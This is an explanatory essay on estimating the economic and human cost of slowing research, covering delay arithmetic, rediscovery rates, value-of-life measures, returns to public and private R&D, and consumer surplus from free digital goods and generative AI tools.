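# Estimating the value lost when scientific and technological progress is slowed

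## What is lost when science and technology slow down?

Governments and funders can slow research by banning an experiment, requiring a licence for it, holding back approval of a finished product, or ending funding. A suppression regime is a lasting arrangement that detects and stops chosen lines of research or technology. Its supporters usually want it because they fear what the research might lead to. The most extreme of these fears concerns existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The losses from such a regime are harder to see than its purpose because they are benefits that never arrive, such as a new drug or a higher wage.

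Economists and philosophers have still tried to estimate these losses, and there is reason to expect them to be large. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, cite an estimate that income per person in the United States is 25 times its level in 1820. Economists commonly regard scientific and technological progress as a main cause of that rise and of longer lives.

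### Late, lower or never

The simplest loss comes from a benefit arriving late. If a vaccine reaches clinics in 2035 instead of 2032, three years of patients go without it. New patients from 2035 onwards are as well off as they would have been without the delay. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the reverse case in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where faster progress gives people earlier access to prosperity and technology.

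A short pause in innovation can also lower income or health permanently, whereas a late vaccine does no further harm once it arrives. Jones and Summers imagine a country that halts all innovation for one year and then carries out every project it had planned. The economy reaches each later level of productivity a year late, so in every later year people are poorer by one year's growth. With American long-run growth of about 1.8 per cent, they would be roughly that much poorer in both the fifth year and the fiftieth. The gap closes only if research later runs faster than it otherwise would have.

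In a second version of the thought experiment, the country stops innovating for ever. Income per head then stays flat instead of growing at 1.8 per cent a year, so after fifty years it is about two-fifths of what it would have been. Both versions assume that growth in income per head comes from innovation, an assumption that Jones and Summers later qualify.

A slowdown can also mean that a discovery is never made. The yearly loss then has no end date, and nobody can examine the missing discovery to estimate its value. Examples are hard to name for the same reason. An online discussion, *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, tentatively offers Claude Shannon's information theory as a near miss. The closest earlier work was twenty years old and lacked the core ideas, so without Shannon the theory might have taken a long time to appear.

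### The arithmetic of delay

If a hypothetical new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year and a moratorium delays it by three years, the delay leads to 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. Far more people die in those three years, but most die from conditions the treatment does not affect, and some patients with the disease it treats would have died even with it. The loss stops growing once the treatment is in use.

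New treatments seldom reach everybody at once. This spreads the loss from a delay over more years but does not by itself change the total. If the treatment would have saved 20,000 lives in its first year, 60,000 in its second and 100,000 in every year after that, the moratorium pushes the whole schedule back by three years. The delayed schedule then saves 20,000, 60,000, 100,000, 80,000 and 40,000 fewer lives over the first five years. The total loss is again 300,000 lives, spread over five years instead of three. It would be smaller if something better would have replaced the treatment before it came into full use, and larger if later treatments build on this one and are delayed as well.

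Now suppose that a second laboratory would have found the same treatment one year after the first. If the moratorium binds only the first laboratory, patients wait one year and the loss falls to 100,000 lives. If it binds only the second, no lives are lost, because the first still finds the treatment sooner. If it binds both for the full three years, the loss is again 300,000 lives, which is three times the sum of the losses from stopping each laboratory alone. This difference matters a good deal for bans, which usually bind more than one team.

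### What would have happened otherwise

Every figure in that example depends on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened otherwise. A loss is the difference between two histories, and because only one of them happens, the estimator has to construct the other.

Railways are the classic case. The economic historian Robert Fogel imagined America with canals but no railways, and found that transport would still have been good and cheap. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*, he concluded that railways raised output per head in 1890 by only a few per cent. More recent work, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, estimates that American productivity in 1890 would have been 25 per cent lower without the expanded rail network. Earlier estimates put the loss at 3.2 or 2.7 per cent of GDP.

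The estimates differ by a factor of about eight, even though they cover the same invention, country and year. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about the rest of the economy. The newer work allows for productive firms that could not get enough capital or that charged well above their costs. Railways helped such firms expand, and the whole economy gains more from that expansion than it would if markets already worked smoothly. A counterfactual therefore includes assumptions about how people and firms would have responded, as well as a guess about which machine they would have used.

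The largest unknown in research is usually whether and when somebody else would have made the discovery. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies, almost all of which were invented by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. If that held for all research, very little would be lost by stopping one team.

Duplicate discoveries do not seem to be common across research as a whole. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects attempts to count them across whole fields instead of listing famous ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the typical project was half finished, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model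 in one databank, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Only about 0.02 per cent of American patents were involved in formal contests between applicants over who invented something first.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly how long an abandoned idea would go undiscovered. If someone else has a chance p of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is (1 − p)²⁰. This is 67 per cent if p is 2 per cent, 54 per cent if p is 3 per cent, and 12 per cent if p is 10 per cent. Clancy acknowledges that simultaneous discovery is a weak basis for estimating later rediscovery, since the yearly chance may rise or fall as more of a field's ideas are published.

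The higher rate probably fits important ideas better. Scientists can often see in advance which problems matter, and more of them work on those problems. The most popular cluster of proteins, for example, drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy thinks that if the first researchers missed a big idea, others would find it, but that this is mostly not true of details. He thinks the discoveries most at risk of being lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. This would also explain why lists of famous inventions, like the surveys Lemley uses, include so many that more than one person made independently.

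Suppose, in the case of the invented treatment, that a ban permanently stops the first laboratory but binds nobody else. With a constant yearly chance of rediscovery, p, the average wait is about 1/p years, which is ten years at 10 per cent and forty years at 2.5 per cent. The expected loss is then one million or four million lives, if no other cure is found in the meantime. A treatment that could save so many lives would draw rivals, so the smaller figure is more believable, and even it may be too high.

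Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, go further and argue that several researchers tend to make the same breakthrough independently, and that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had each displaced an older one, meaning that researchers who cited the new paper tended to stop citing the old one, and grouped those that had displaced the same paper. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for instance, reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems within about a year of each other, and science would have advanced with either version. On this view, funding and institutions affect how and when breakthroughs happen but have little effect on whether they happen.

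Two papers that displace the same predecessor need not be substitutes for each other, though, and a database of published papers cannot contain a discovery that nobody made. There is also some evidence that scientific communities work on different problems when politics separates them. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the two sides' papers became less similar in topic with each year of fighting. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. Even if Li and colleagues are right and someone would eventually make a given discovery anyway, it may still come late, and in the invented example 100,000 people die for each year of delay.

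### Measures of life, health and money

Analysts need common units to compare such losses with one another or with the cost of research. For deaths, they usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people are willing to pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. One fewer person would be expected to die, and together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. It is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Economists infer these amounts from choices that trade money against danger, such as buying smoke detectors or car safety options.

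Agencies use different values for a statistical life. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of their study. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes rose. At the 2025 figure, the 300,000 lives in the invented example come to about $4.3 trillion. That figure is based on what Americans would pay. The value is lower where people have less money, and a worldwide estimate has to account for that in some way.

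EPA also applies the same value of a statistical life at every age, whereas a count of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) depends on how long each patient has left to live. NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments, defines one QALY in its *Glossary* as one year of life in perfect health. Analysts estimate the years a patient has left after a treatment and weight each year by a quality score between 0 and 1, so two years at a score of 0.5 also make one QALY. If the invented treatment gives each patient two more years in full health, the three-year delay loses 600,000 QALYs. If it saves small children who would go on to live sixty healthy years, the same delay and the same number of deaths lose 18 million.

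Analysts account for the timing of a loss with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future benefits against present ones. At 3 per cent, $103 next year counts as $100 today. The effect grows with time. If the $4.3 trillion loss fell thirty years from now, it would count as about $1.8 trillion at 3 per cent and just under $1 trillion at 5 per cent. Permanent losses are even more sensitive to the rate. Jones and Summers value a permanent gain of g per cent at g divided by the discount rate, so a loss of 1.8 per cent of today's income in every future year equals 36 per cent of one year's income at a rate of 5 per cent, and 90 per cent at 2 per cent. Whether anyone should discount future lives in this way, as opposed to future money, is both a moral and an economic question.

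The social return to research is its benefit to everyone, compared with its cost. It can be far higher than the inventor's own return, because users, imitators and later inventors gain from an idea they did not pay for. It can also be lower, when a new product mainly takes customers from an old one or when several teams pay to solve the same problem. Jones and Summers's simplest calculation gives over $10 of benefit for each dollar of research and development.

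### One technology, one field, or research in general

The same measures produce very different estimates depending on how much research a regime stops. If it bans one technology, the loss is the difference in value between that technology and the next best alternative, such as canals in Fogel's study of American railroads. The scientists involved can also move to other problems, and what they discover there offsets part of the loss. A ban on a whole field also stops the rival teams that could have made the same discoveries, which is why losing a single discovery can seem unimportant when only one team is stopped. Substitutes must then come from other fields or from countries that have not joined the ban. If all research slows down everywhere, no such substitutes are available, and the loss should be estimated with the calculation that delays the whole economy.

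Evidence about one of these cases is a poor guide to another. Studies of single technologies tend to choose successful ones, and Jones and Summers warn that such studies may overstate the return to research in general because they leave out the failures. Their own figures cover the whole economy, including failed projects and duplicated effort, but a government cannot use that average to estimate the loss from banning research in one field. An average return is also a better guide to the loss from stopping all research than to the loss from cutting its budget by 5%, since the projects cut may be better or worse than the typical one.

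A general slowdown delays the benefits of research along with any hazards, while a narrower regime can change the order in which they arrive. Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that a standard case for speeding up progress depends on whether doing so would also bring forward the end of humanity, which nobody knows. Ord suggests that one way around this problem is to advance some kinds of progress relative to others. To do this, a regulator would have to distinguish dangerous lines of research from useful ones before anyone has seen the results.

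## How much income does research produce?

Jones and Summers estimate that research produces over $10 in benefits for each dollar spent. They imagine a one-year halt to research and compare the income lost in every later year with the money the country would save by not funding research that year.

Call income per person y, research spending per person x, the growth rate g and the discount rate r. The halt saves x, which is a share x/y of one year's income. The permanent loss of income is worth g/r today, since a fund of that size earning interest at r would pay out g each year for ever. The benefit-cost ratio is the loss divided by the saving:

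(g/r) ÷ (x/y)

With American growth of 1.8 per cent and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the loss is 0.36 of one year's income. Spending on public and private research and development (R&D) has been about 2.7 per cent of output. Dividing 0.36 by 0.027 gives 13.3, so the average dollar spent on research yields about $13 of benefits in today's money.

The formula still holds when income grows, even though 1.8 per cent of a growing income is a growing sum, because the cost of research grows at the same rate. All future income is worth y/(r − g) today if research continues for ever, and y/r if research stops for ever and income stays flat. The difference is gy/[r(r − g)], and the research that produces it costs x/(r − g). Dividing the difference by the cost cancels r − g and leaves the same ratio as before.

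A discount rate of 1 per cent raises the ratio to 66.7, and a rate of 7 per cent lowers it to 9.5. Jones and Summers also calculate that benefits would equal costs at a discount rate of g divided by x/y, or 67 per cent a year.

### Corrections to the simple calculation

This first calculation gives R&D the credit for all growth in income per head, and it assumes that the benefits arrive at once. It also leaves out some benefits. Jones and Summers change one assumption at a time, with these results:

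| Change to the calculation | Benefit per $1 of research |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| A third of growth comes from extra capital | $8.9 |
| New ideas also require all the extra capital per worker | $4.0 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year | $18.1 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.5 |
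| Longer life counts as income | $15.8 to $31.9 |
| G7 growth and research spending replace the American figures | $17.6 |

Accounting for capital lowers the estimate most. Workers produce more partly because they have more buildings and machines. If a new idea works just as well with old equipment, economists can separate the two contributions, and they attribute two-thirds of the gain to research. But a new microprocessor design is useless until somebody builds the chip. For inventions like this, the investment is part of the cost of innovation. American capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, so keeping that ratio steady while income per head grows by 1.8 per cent a year takes investment of 6.3 per cent of output a year. Adding the 2.7 per cent spent on research brings the cost to 9 per cent, which lowers the estimate to 0.36/0.09 = 4.

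Some productivity gains may require no investment. Output at an ironworks in Horndal, Sweden, rose without any apparent investment, which economists call the Horndal effect. Jones and Summers reply that most such learning by doing follows an earlier expense. Aircraft workers, for example, get faster with practice, but only after somebody has designed the aircraft and built the factory. Jones and Summers therefore treat such learning as a delayed benefit of the original spending. To adjust for gains that required no investment, they suggest multiplying the ratio by the share of growth that did.

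If half of growth required no research spending, the $4.0 return in the table would fall to $2.0, although the paper concludes that even very conservative assumptions rarely bring the return below $4.

The upward corrections add benefits that measured income misses or that reach other countries. If statisticians overstate inflation because they miss improvements in quality, real growth was faster than the official figures show. Counting longer life as income raises the ratio further, though Jones and Summers call these health figures especially speculative. Gains from foreign research matter less than they appear to in the table. Once the calculation includes the cost of all the extra capital per worker, the G7 figure falls from $17.6 to $4.3, compared with $4.0 for the United States alone.

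Jones and Summers conservatively estimate that research returns about $5 per dollar spent, and they think reasonable allowances for inflation or health can raise this to $10 or $20. These figures are from the version published in 2022. In the abstract of the working paper, last revised on 18 February 2026, they still conclude that benefits are many multiples of costs, even under conservative assumptions.

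The range shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions, and is not a statistical margin of error. Every figure also assumes that income per head would stop growing, or nearly stop, without investment in innovation. No country has tried going without such investment, so it helps to compare the results with evidence from actual changes in research spending.

### Spillovers between firms

One older approach adds up the costs and benefits of a single invention. Zvi Griliches did this for hybrid corn in 1958 and found about $7 of benefit per dollar of research, though such studies tend to choose successful inventions like hybrid corn.

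Later economists therefore looked at large numbers of firms and asked whether one firm's productivity rises when others do more research. But firms in a promising field may all spend more on research and become more productive, even if none learns from the others. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) addressed this problem by using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some American firms than for others. They estimated a social return of 55 per cent on private research. A survey that Jones and Summers cite puts the return to the firms doing the research at 20 to 30 per cent, so other people seem to receive about half of the benefit or more.

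Estimates of spillovers vary considerably between studies, and some economists have found almost none. Comparing neighbouring firms also misses benefits that are distant or slow to appear. General relativity, for instance, later became essential to satellite navigation, but this method would not count a taxi app's profits among the theory's benefits.

### Public research and productivity

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, measured the effect of public research on the whole American economy. They collected the research budgets that Congress approved for five agencies between 1947 and 2019: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation.

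A simple comparison of research budgets with later growth would be misleading if Congress changed the budgets in response to the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find the reasons for 257 large changes in research spending. They set aside 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had aims like reaching the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. They followed productivity for fifteen years after each change, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, private research and the share prices of technology firms.

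After an increase in non-defence research budgets, productivity barely changed for several years and then rose slowly. A 1 per cent rise in the government's stock of research capital, meaning past research spending less depreciation, raised productivity by about 0.2 per cent after fifteen years. Patents, new science doctorates and technology books all increased before productivity did, as one would expect if the research was causing the gains.

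Part of the 0.2 per cent came from roads, schools and other public works that grew at the same time. Without them, the effect of research is about 0.11 per cent. Government research capital is only about 6 per cent of annual output, so this effect implies a high return, which Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate at 140 to 210 per cent a year for non-defence research, with a preferred figure of 171 per cent. At that rate, each extra dollar of research capital adds $1.71 to output every year, as long as the government replaces the 16 cents that depreciate each year. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the benefit per dollar is 1.71/(0.07 + 0.16), or about $7.43. The Congressional Budget Office calculated a similar figure of $7.60 in 2025.

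The estimates show no clear long-run gain from defence research, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. Secrecy is one plausible reason, because private firms cannot build on work they never see. If so, a policy that let research continue but kept the results secret could still lose much of the income. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because defence budgets also fund more product development and less basic science.

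The non-defence result depends quite heavily on the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the space race began. Leaving out NASA hardly changes the main estimate but makes it less precise, and leaving out those years weakens the statistical evidence further. The estimates have also come down since an earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D*, which gave a range of 150 to 300 per cent.

Fieldhouse and Mertens argue that their result fits those of Jones and Summers and of Bloom and his co-authors. If all American research returns 67 per cent, non-defence public research 171 per cent and defence research nothing, then private research must return about 56 per cent, almost exactly the 55 per cent that Bloom and his co-authors found. But this match depends on the 67 per cent figure, which assumes that research pays off immediately. With a delay of six and a half years, Jones and Summers's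 own figure falls to 20 per cent. It matters more that three quite different methods all give returns well above those on ordinary investment.

### A pause compared with a permanent slowdown

A lasting regime can do more damage than a pause because it may lower the growth rate itself. Economists often express this damage as a consumption-equivalent loss, the permanent percentage cut in spending that would leave people equally badly off. They must also assume how much extra money is worth to richer people. A common choice is logarithmic utility, under which a 10 per cent rise in spending adds the same amount of wellbeing at any income.

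Suppose growth is lower by Δg for ever. After t years the logarithm of consumption is lower by Δg × t, so the loss keeps growing. If ρ is the rate at which wellbeing in later years counts for less, the discounted sum of these losses is Δg/ρ². A permanent cut in spending by a small fraction λ costs λ/ρ. The two are equal when

λ ≈ Δg/ρ

For large losses the exact figure is 1 − e^(−Δg/ρ), which is somewhat smaller.

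If a regime permanently reduced growth from 1.8 to 1.3 per cent, the loss at a discount rate of 2 per cent would be about 0.5/2, or 25 per cent of consumption (22 per cent with the exact formula). At 5 per cent, it would be about 10 per cent. A one-year pause in growth would reduce consumption by about 1.8 per cent at either rate, because the shortfall is the same in every later year. At 2 per cent, the permanent slowdown is therefore as bad as a pause of about fourteen years. If growth instead returned to 1.8 per cent after twenty years but consumption never caught up, the loss at the same discount rate would be about 8 per cent.

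The discount rate in this formula applies to wellbeing, whereas Jones and Summers discount money. When incomes are growing, the rate for money is higher than the rate for wellbeing, because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. With logarithmic utility and growth of 1.8 per cent, a 5 per cent discount rate on money corresponds to a 3.2 per cent rate on wellbeing. At that rate, the slowdown would cost about 14 or 15 per cent of consumption. The money saved on research has not been subtracted from any of these figures. It would be at most 2.7 per cent of output a year, even if research stopped completely.

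### Would the next dollar do as well?

A budget cut that removed only the least useful projects would reduce income by less than Jones and Summers's average implies, but they doubt that funders can identify those projects in advance. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for new companies predicted almost nothing about later returns, and basic science is probably harder to judge. If nobody can rank the projects, those lost in a small cut should be about as good as the rest. This argument applies to budget cuts across many fields but is less useful for a ban on one field, because a regulator who chooses research by its danger may also be selecting unusually valuable or unusually useless research.

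More researchers may also get in each other's way. To allow for this, Jones and Summers use a model in which the growth rate of productivity is δA^(θ−1)L^σ, where A is the level of productivity, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent σ shows how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. The exponent θ shows how far past discoveries help or hinder new ones. The return on an extra dollar is then the average return multiplied by

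σ ÷ [1 + (σ − θ)(g/r)]

When σ and θ are both 1, this equals 1, and an extra dollar returns as much as the average one. Nobody knows the true values, so Jones and Summers choose pairs that fit past growth. These pairs reduce the starting figure of $13.3 to between $3.7 and $11.4. In the lowest case, doubling the research effort would increase discoveries at the time by only 17 per cent.

The corrections for capital apply here too. Multiplying the least favourable factor, 0.28, by the $4.0 from the earlier table gives a return of about $1.10 per dollar spent, barely more than the cost. A middle factor of 0.68 and a less severe allowance for capital give about $3.60. Research still looks like a good investment under most combinations of these assumptions, but a small cut might lose much less value per dollar than the headline average.

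### If ideas are getting harder to find

Jones and Summers cite work by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), among others, as evidence that research effort must keep increasing just to keep productivity growing at a constant rate. One explanation is that scientists make the easier discoveries first. Estimates of past returns already reflect some of this difficulty, because they compare actual growth with actual spending. Future returns could still be lower if discoveries keep getting harder.

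If every discovery makes the next one harder, a country that misses some discoveries during a slowdown still has easier ones left to make. In the model above with θ below 1, long-run growth equals σn/(1 − θ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. The number itself does not appear in the formula. A permanent cut in research therefore lowers the level of income but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged.

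If a regime permanently removes a tenth of all researchers and growth is proportional to their number, growth falls from 1.8 to 1.62 per cent for ever. With wellbeing discounted at 2 per cent, the loss is nearly 9 per cent of consumption. If instead θ = 0 and σ = 0.9, one of the pairs that fit past growth, the growth rate falls by almost as much at first but slowly recovers. Productivity ends up about 9 per cent lower than it would have been, but half of this gap takes 38 years to appear, so the discounted loss is only about 4 per cent of consumption. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the losses are about 16 per cent in the first model and 6 per cent in the second, so the choice between them matters most to people who care a lot about the distant future.

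Even the loss from a one-year pause fades in the second model. The number of potential researchers keeps growing during the pause, so when research resumes, more people work on it, and their problems are easier than they would otherwise have been. Income in the fiftieth year would be about 0.7 per cent lower, instead of 1.8 per cent. But income catches up slowly, and people would be poorer throughout.

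### Cuts to American federal research

In 2025, plans to shrink American research agencies led economists to apply these findings to actual budgets. *Preliminary Estimates of the Macroeconomic Costs of Cutting Federal Funding* (González, Montecino and Ramaswamy, 2025) estimated that a permanent 25 per cent cut to federal funding for non-defence research would lower GDP by 3.8 per cent. A 50 per cent cut would lower it by 7.6 per cent and leave the average American about $10,000 a year poorer than on the historical trend, while saving about $260 per person in spending. The losses would take roughly 25 to 30 years to appear.

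Their calculation uses the 0.11 per cent effect that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated, so a 25 per cent cut lowers productivity by 2.75 per cent. Lower productivity makes investment less profitable, so firms hold 4.3 per cent less capital, and GDP falls by more than productivity does. Halving one agency's research budget would lower GDP by 0.7 per cent for the NSF, 1.1 per cent for the Department of Energy and 2.2 per cent for NASA. The loss would be largest for the NIH, which has the largest budget.

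These estimates are probably too high, because González and colleagues apply the 0.11 to non-defence research alone. Fieldhouse and Mertens explain that 0.11 is the figure for all government research capital, about half of which has been non-defence, and that the figure for non-defence research is 0.06. Non-defence research capital has averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP, so an effect of 0.11 would imply a return of about 280 per cent, well above Fieldhouse and Mertens's range of 140 to 210 per cent. Using 0.06 instead lowers the estimated loss to roughly 2 per cent of GDP for a 25 per cent cut and roughly 4 per cent for a 50 per cent cut. These losses are still large compared with the savings, which are about 0.15 and 0.3 per cent of GDP a year.

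González and colleagues give two reasons why the true loss could be higher than their estimate. They leave out any fall in private research that might follow the public cuts, and their model lets research affect only the level of income. If research also affected long-run growth, the income gap would keep widening.

It is also uncertain whether cuts do as much harm as increases do good, since about two-thirds of the 257 budget changes that Fieldhouse and Mertens examined were increases. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) describes a study by Babina and colleagues of sudden falls in federal funding at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. Researchers in the affected fields published less, especially work that others cited often, and founded fewer high-technology companies. They produced more patents, apparently because private money replaced some of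 the public money, but other inventors cited those patents less.

Past deficit reductions are a poor guide to the effects of cutting non-defence research, because Congress usually took the money from defence research and spared or even increased the non-defence budget. The measured gains come from non-defence research, so Fieldhouse and Mertens expect a package that cut it instead to slow productivity more.

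Most of these estimates count only American losses. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues find that American public research also raises productivity abroad, mainly in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They roughly calculate that the worldwide return on non-defence research is about twice the American return. On that estimate, a cut that cost Americans 2 per cent of their GDP would also cost people in other countries about the same amount in dollars.

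## What gains from innovation does GDP miss?

The estimates so far measure losses in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year, or in productivity figures based on it. GDP counts a product at the price buyers pay. Many buyers would have paid more, and economists call the difference consumer surplus.

Suppose a million households each pay $50 a year for a printed encyclopedia that is worth $80 to them. The sales add $50 million to GDP, and the households get $30 million of surplus. Then a free online encyclopedia worth $90 a year to each household replaces it. The surplus rises to $90 million. The households spend the $50 they save on other things, so total spending stays the same although they are $60 million a year better off. If a ban had prevented the online encyclopedia, the loss would not appear in total spending.

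Real GDP, which statisticians adjust for changes in prices, can capture some of this gain. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) accepts that real GDP can be a good guide to wellbeing when goods have prices and statisticians adjust those prices properly for quality, but argues that it fails for free goods. Even for goods with prices, the quality adjustment can be badly wrong.

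### The price of light

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), William Nordhaus tested official price indexes on light, which people have bought for thousands of years. He estimated the price of light itself, rather than the price of candles, lamp oil or electricity. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood and measured the firelight with a light meter, then measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil.

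HumanProgress, a website about long-run trends, lists Nordhaus's results in lumens, a unit of visible light, per watt. An open fire gave 0.002, a sesame-oil lamp 0.06, a whale-wax candle 0.10 and an 1883 electric bulb 2.6. A 1992 compact fluorescent bulb gave 68, nearly 700 times as much as the candle. Nordhaus combined such efficiencies with fuel prices to calculate what a fixed amount of light cost.

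By the conventional method, the price of light rose by a factor of three to five between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus found that this method overstated price growth by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. These figures imply that the true price fell about 300-fold, even before allowing for the rise in wages. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes estimates of how long people had to work to buy light. Buying as much light as a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour would have taken 41 hours of work in Babylon, about five hours at the time of the American Revolution and less than a second in 1992.

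A conventional price index is inaccurate mainly when people change products. It can track the price of candles from year to year, and later that of kerosene or electricity, but it misses what a household saves by switching from one to the next.

Spending on light is only about 0.72 per cent of GDP, so this error alone does not matter much. If that share had been constant, correcting even a 1,600-fold error would add only about 5 per cent to the total rise in real income since 1800. Nordhaus's larger claim is that official figures may significantly understate real wage growth because they contain similar errors for other goods. Such errors are plausible for transport or communication but much less so for bread, and light is probably close to an extreme case.

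### How much of the value innovators keep

Nordhaus later estimated that the firms that innovate receive 2.2 per cent of the gain from innovation (*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, 2004).

He worked from how profits and prices in American business moved with productivity between 1948 and 2001. If innovators kept most of the gains, their profits would rise with productivity. If competition passed the gains on, prices would fall with costs instead. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the gain as extra profit, beyond a normal return on their investment, and that this profit then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as rivals catch up. The gain to society lasts. With a discount rate of r, the innovators' share of the whole is therefore roughly

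7 per cent × r ÷ (r + 0.20)

which is about 2.2 per cent when r is 9 per cent.

Studies of spillovers between firms suggested that innovators get a larger share, up to half of the benefit, but their measure differs from Nordhaus's. He leaves out the normal return on investment and treats all productivity growth as innovation, including growth that came from public science or from abroad. His figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of what a company earns from its own research.

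Taken literally, the estimate means that society loses about $45 for each dollar of extra profit that a ban prevents. An analyst who adds up only the affected firms' lost profits will therefore miss nearly all of the loss. But multiplying a loss of real GDP by 45 would be wrong, because most of the 98 per cent of gains that firms don't keep as profit reaches people through lower prices, and real GDP includes those gains to the extent that statisticians measure the prices correctly.

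### Paying people to give up free goods

Free goods have no price to correct, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up such goods. This amount, which economists call willingness to accept, measures consumer surplus directly because someone who gives up a good also stops paying for it and will take that saving into account.

In the summers of 2016 and 2017, a market research firm recruited representative samples of American Facebook users. Each person chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum, which ranged from $1 to $1,000 across respondents. So that answers had real consequences, the researchers picked one in every 200 respondents at random and carried out that person's choice, paying only after they had checked that the person had stayed off Facebook. From the share who accepted each sum,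 they estimated that half of users would give up Facebook for a month for $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error are too wide to show whether the value really fell.

European students in a laboratory study placed very different values on different digital services. The median student needed €536 to go without WhatsApp for a month, compared with €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps and nothing for Twitter. In interviews, the students said they used WhatsApp to organise their daily lives with family and friends.

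Brynjolfsson and colleagues also put hypothetical questions to a much larger sample, with 64,940 responses from American internet users and no money changing hands. The question was now about losing every service of one kind for a year. The median values for 2017 were:

| All services of this kind | Median value per year |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
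| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

The values add up to about $32,000 per person per year. Across the nine in ten American adults who used the internet, that would be roughly $7 trillion a year, more than a third of GDP at the time.

That total is almost certainly too high. In another exercise in the same paper, the researchers showed people sets of losses, some of services and others of pay, and asked them to pick the best and worst in each set. On average, people ranked losing all search engines for a year as less bad than earning $1,000 less, and losing the whole internet as less bad than earning $5,000 less. On this evidence, the whole internet was worth at most about $1.1 trillion a year, or under 6 per cent of GDP. The two methods produce similar rankings of the services, with a correlation of 0.91, but very different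 dollar values.

### Generative AI tools

The same method provides an early estimate for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. They asked whether each user would give up all such tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. The average user needed $98 in the first survey and $124.50 in the second. Multiplying by twelve months and the number of users gives a consumer surplus of $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025.

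The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The rise since March came from new users, while the value to each user fell slightly.

A small group of users accounts for most of this surplus. The median user in March 2026 would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, and if everyone had valued them at that amount, the total would have been about $16 billion. But 12 per cent of people refused even $500. The estimate caps valuations at that amount, so the true average could be higher than $124.50.

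Nearly half of the users also used the tools for work. If the tools help them earn more, some of the $172 billion is already in GDP, and adding the whole sum to an estimate of lost income would count that part twice. The same applies to search engines and email, which many people need for their jobs.

### Unstable answers

Survey estimates of what a free service is worth can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked 200 Facebook users the most they would pay for the service, and another 200 the least they would accept to stop using it. The median answers were $1 and $59 a month, he reported in BloombergQuint's *Facebook Users Want to Be Paid a Lot to Quit* (2018). In standard economic theory, the two amounts should be about the same.

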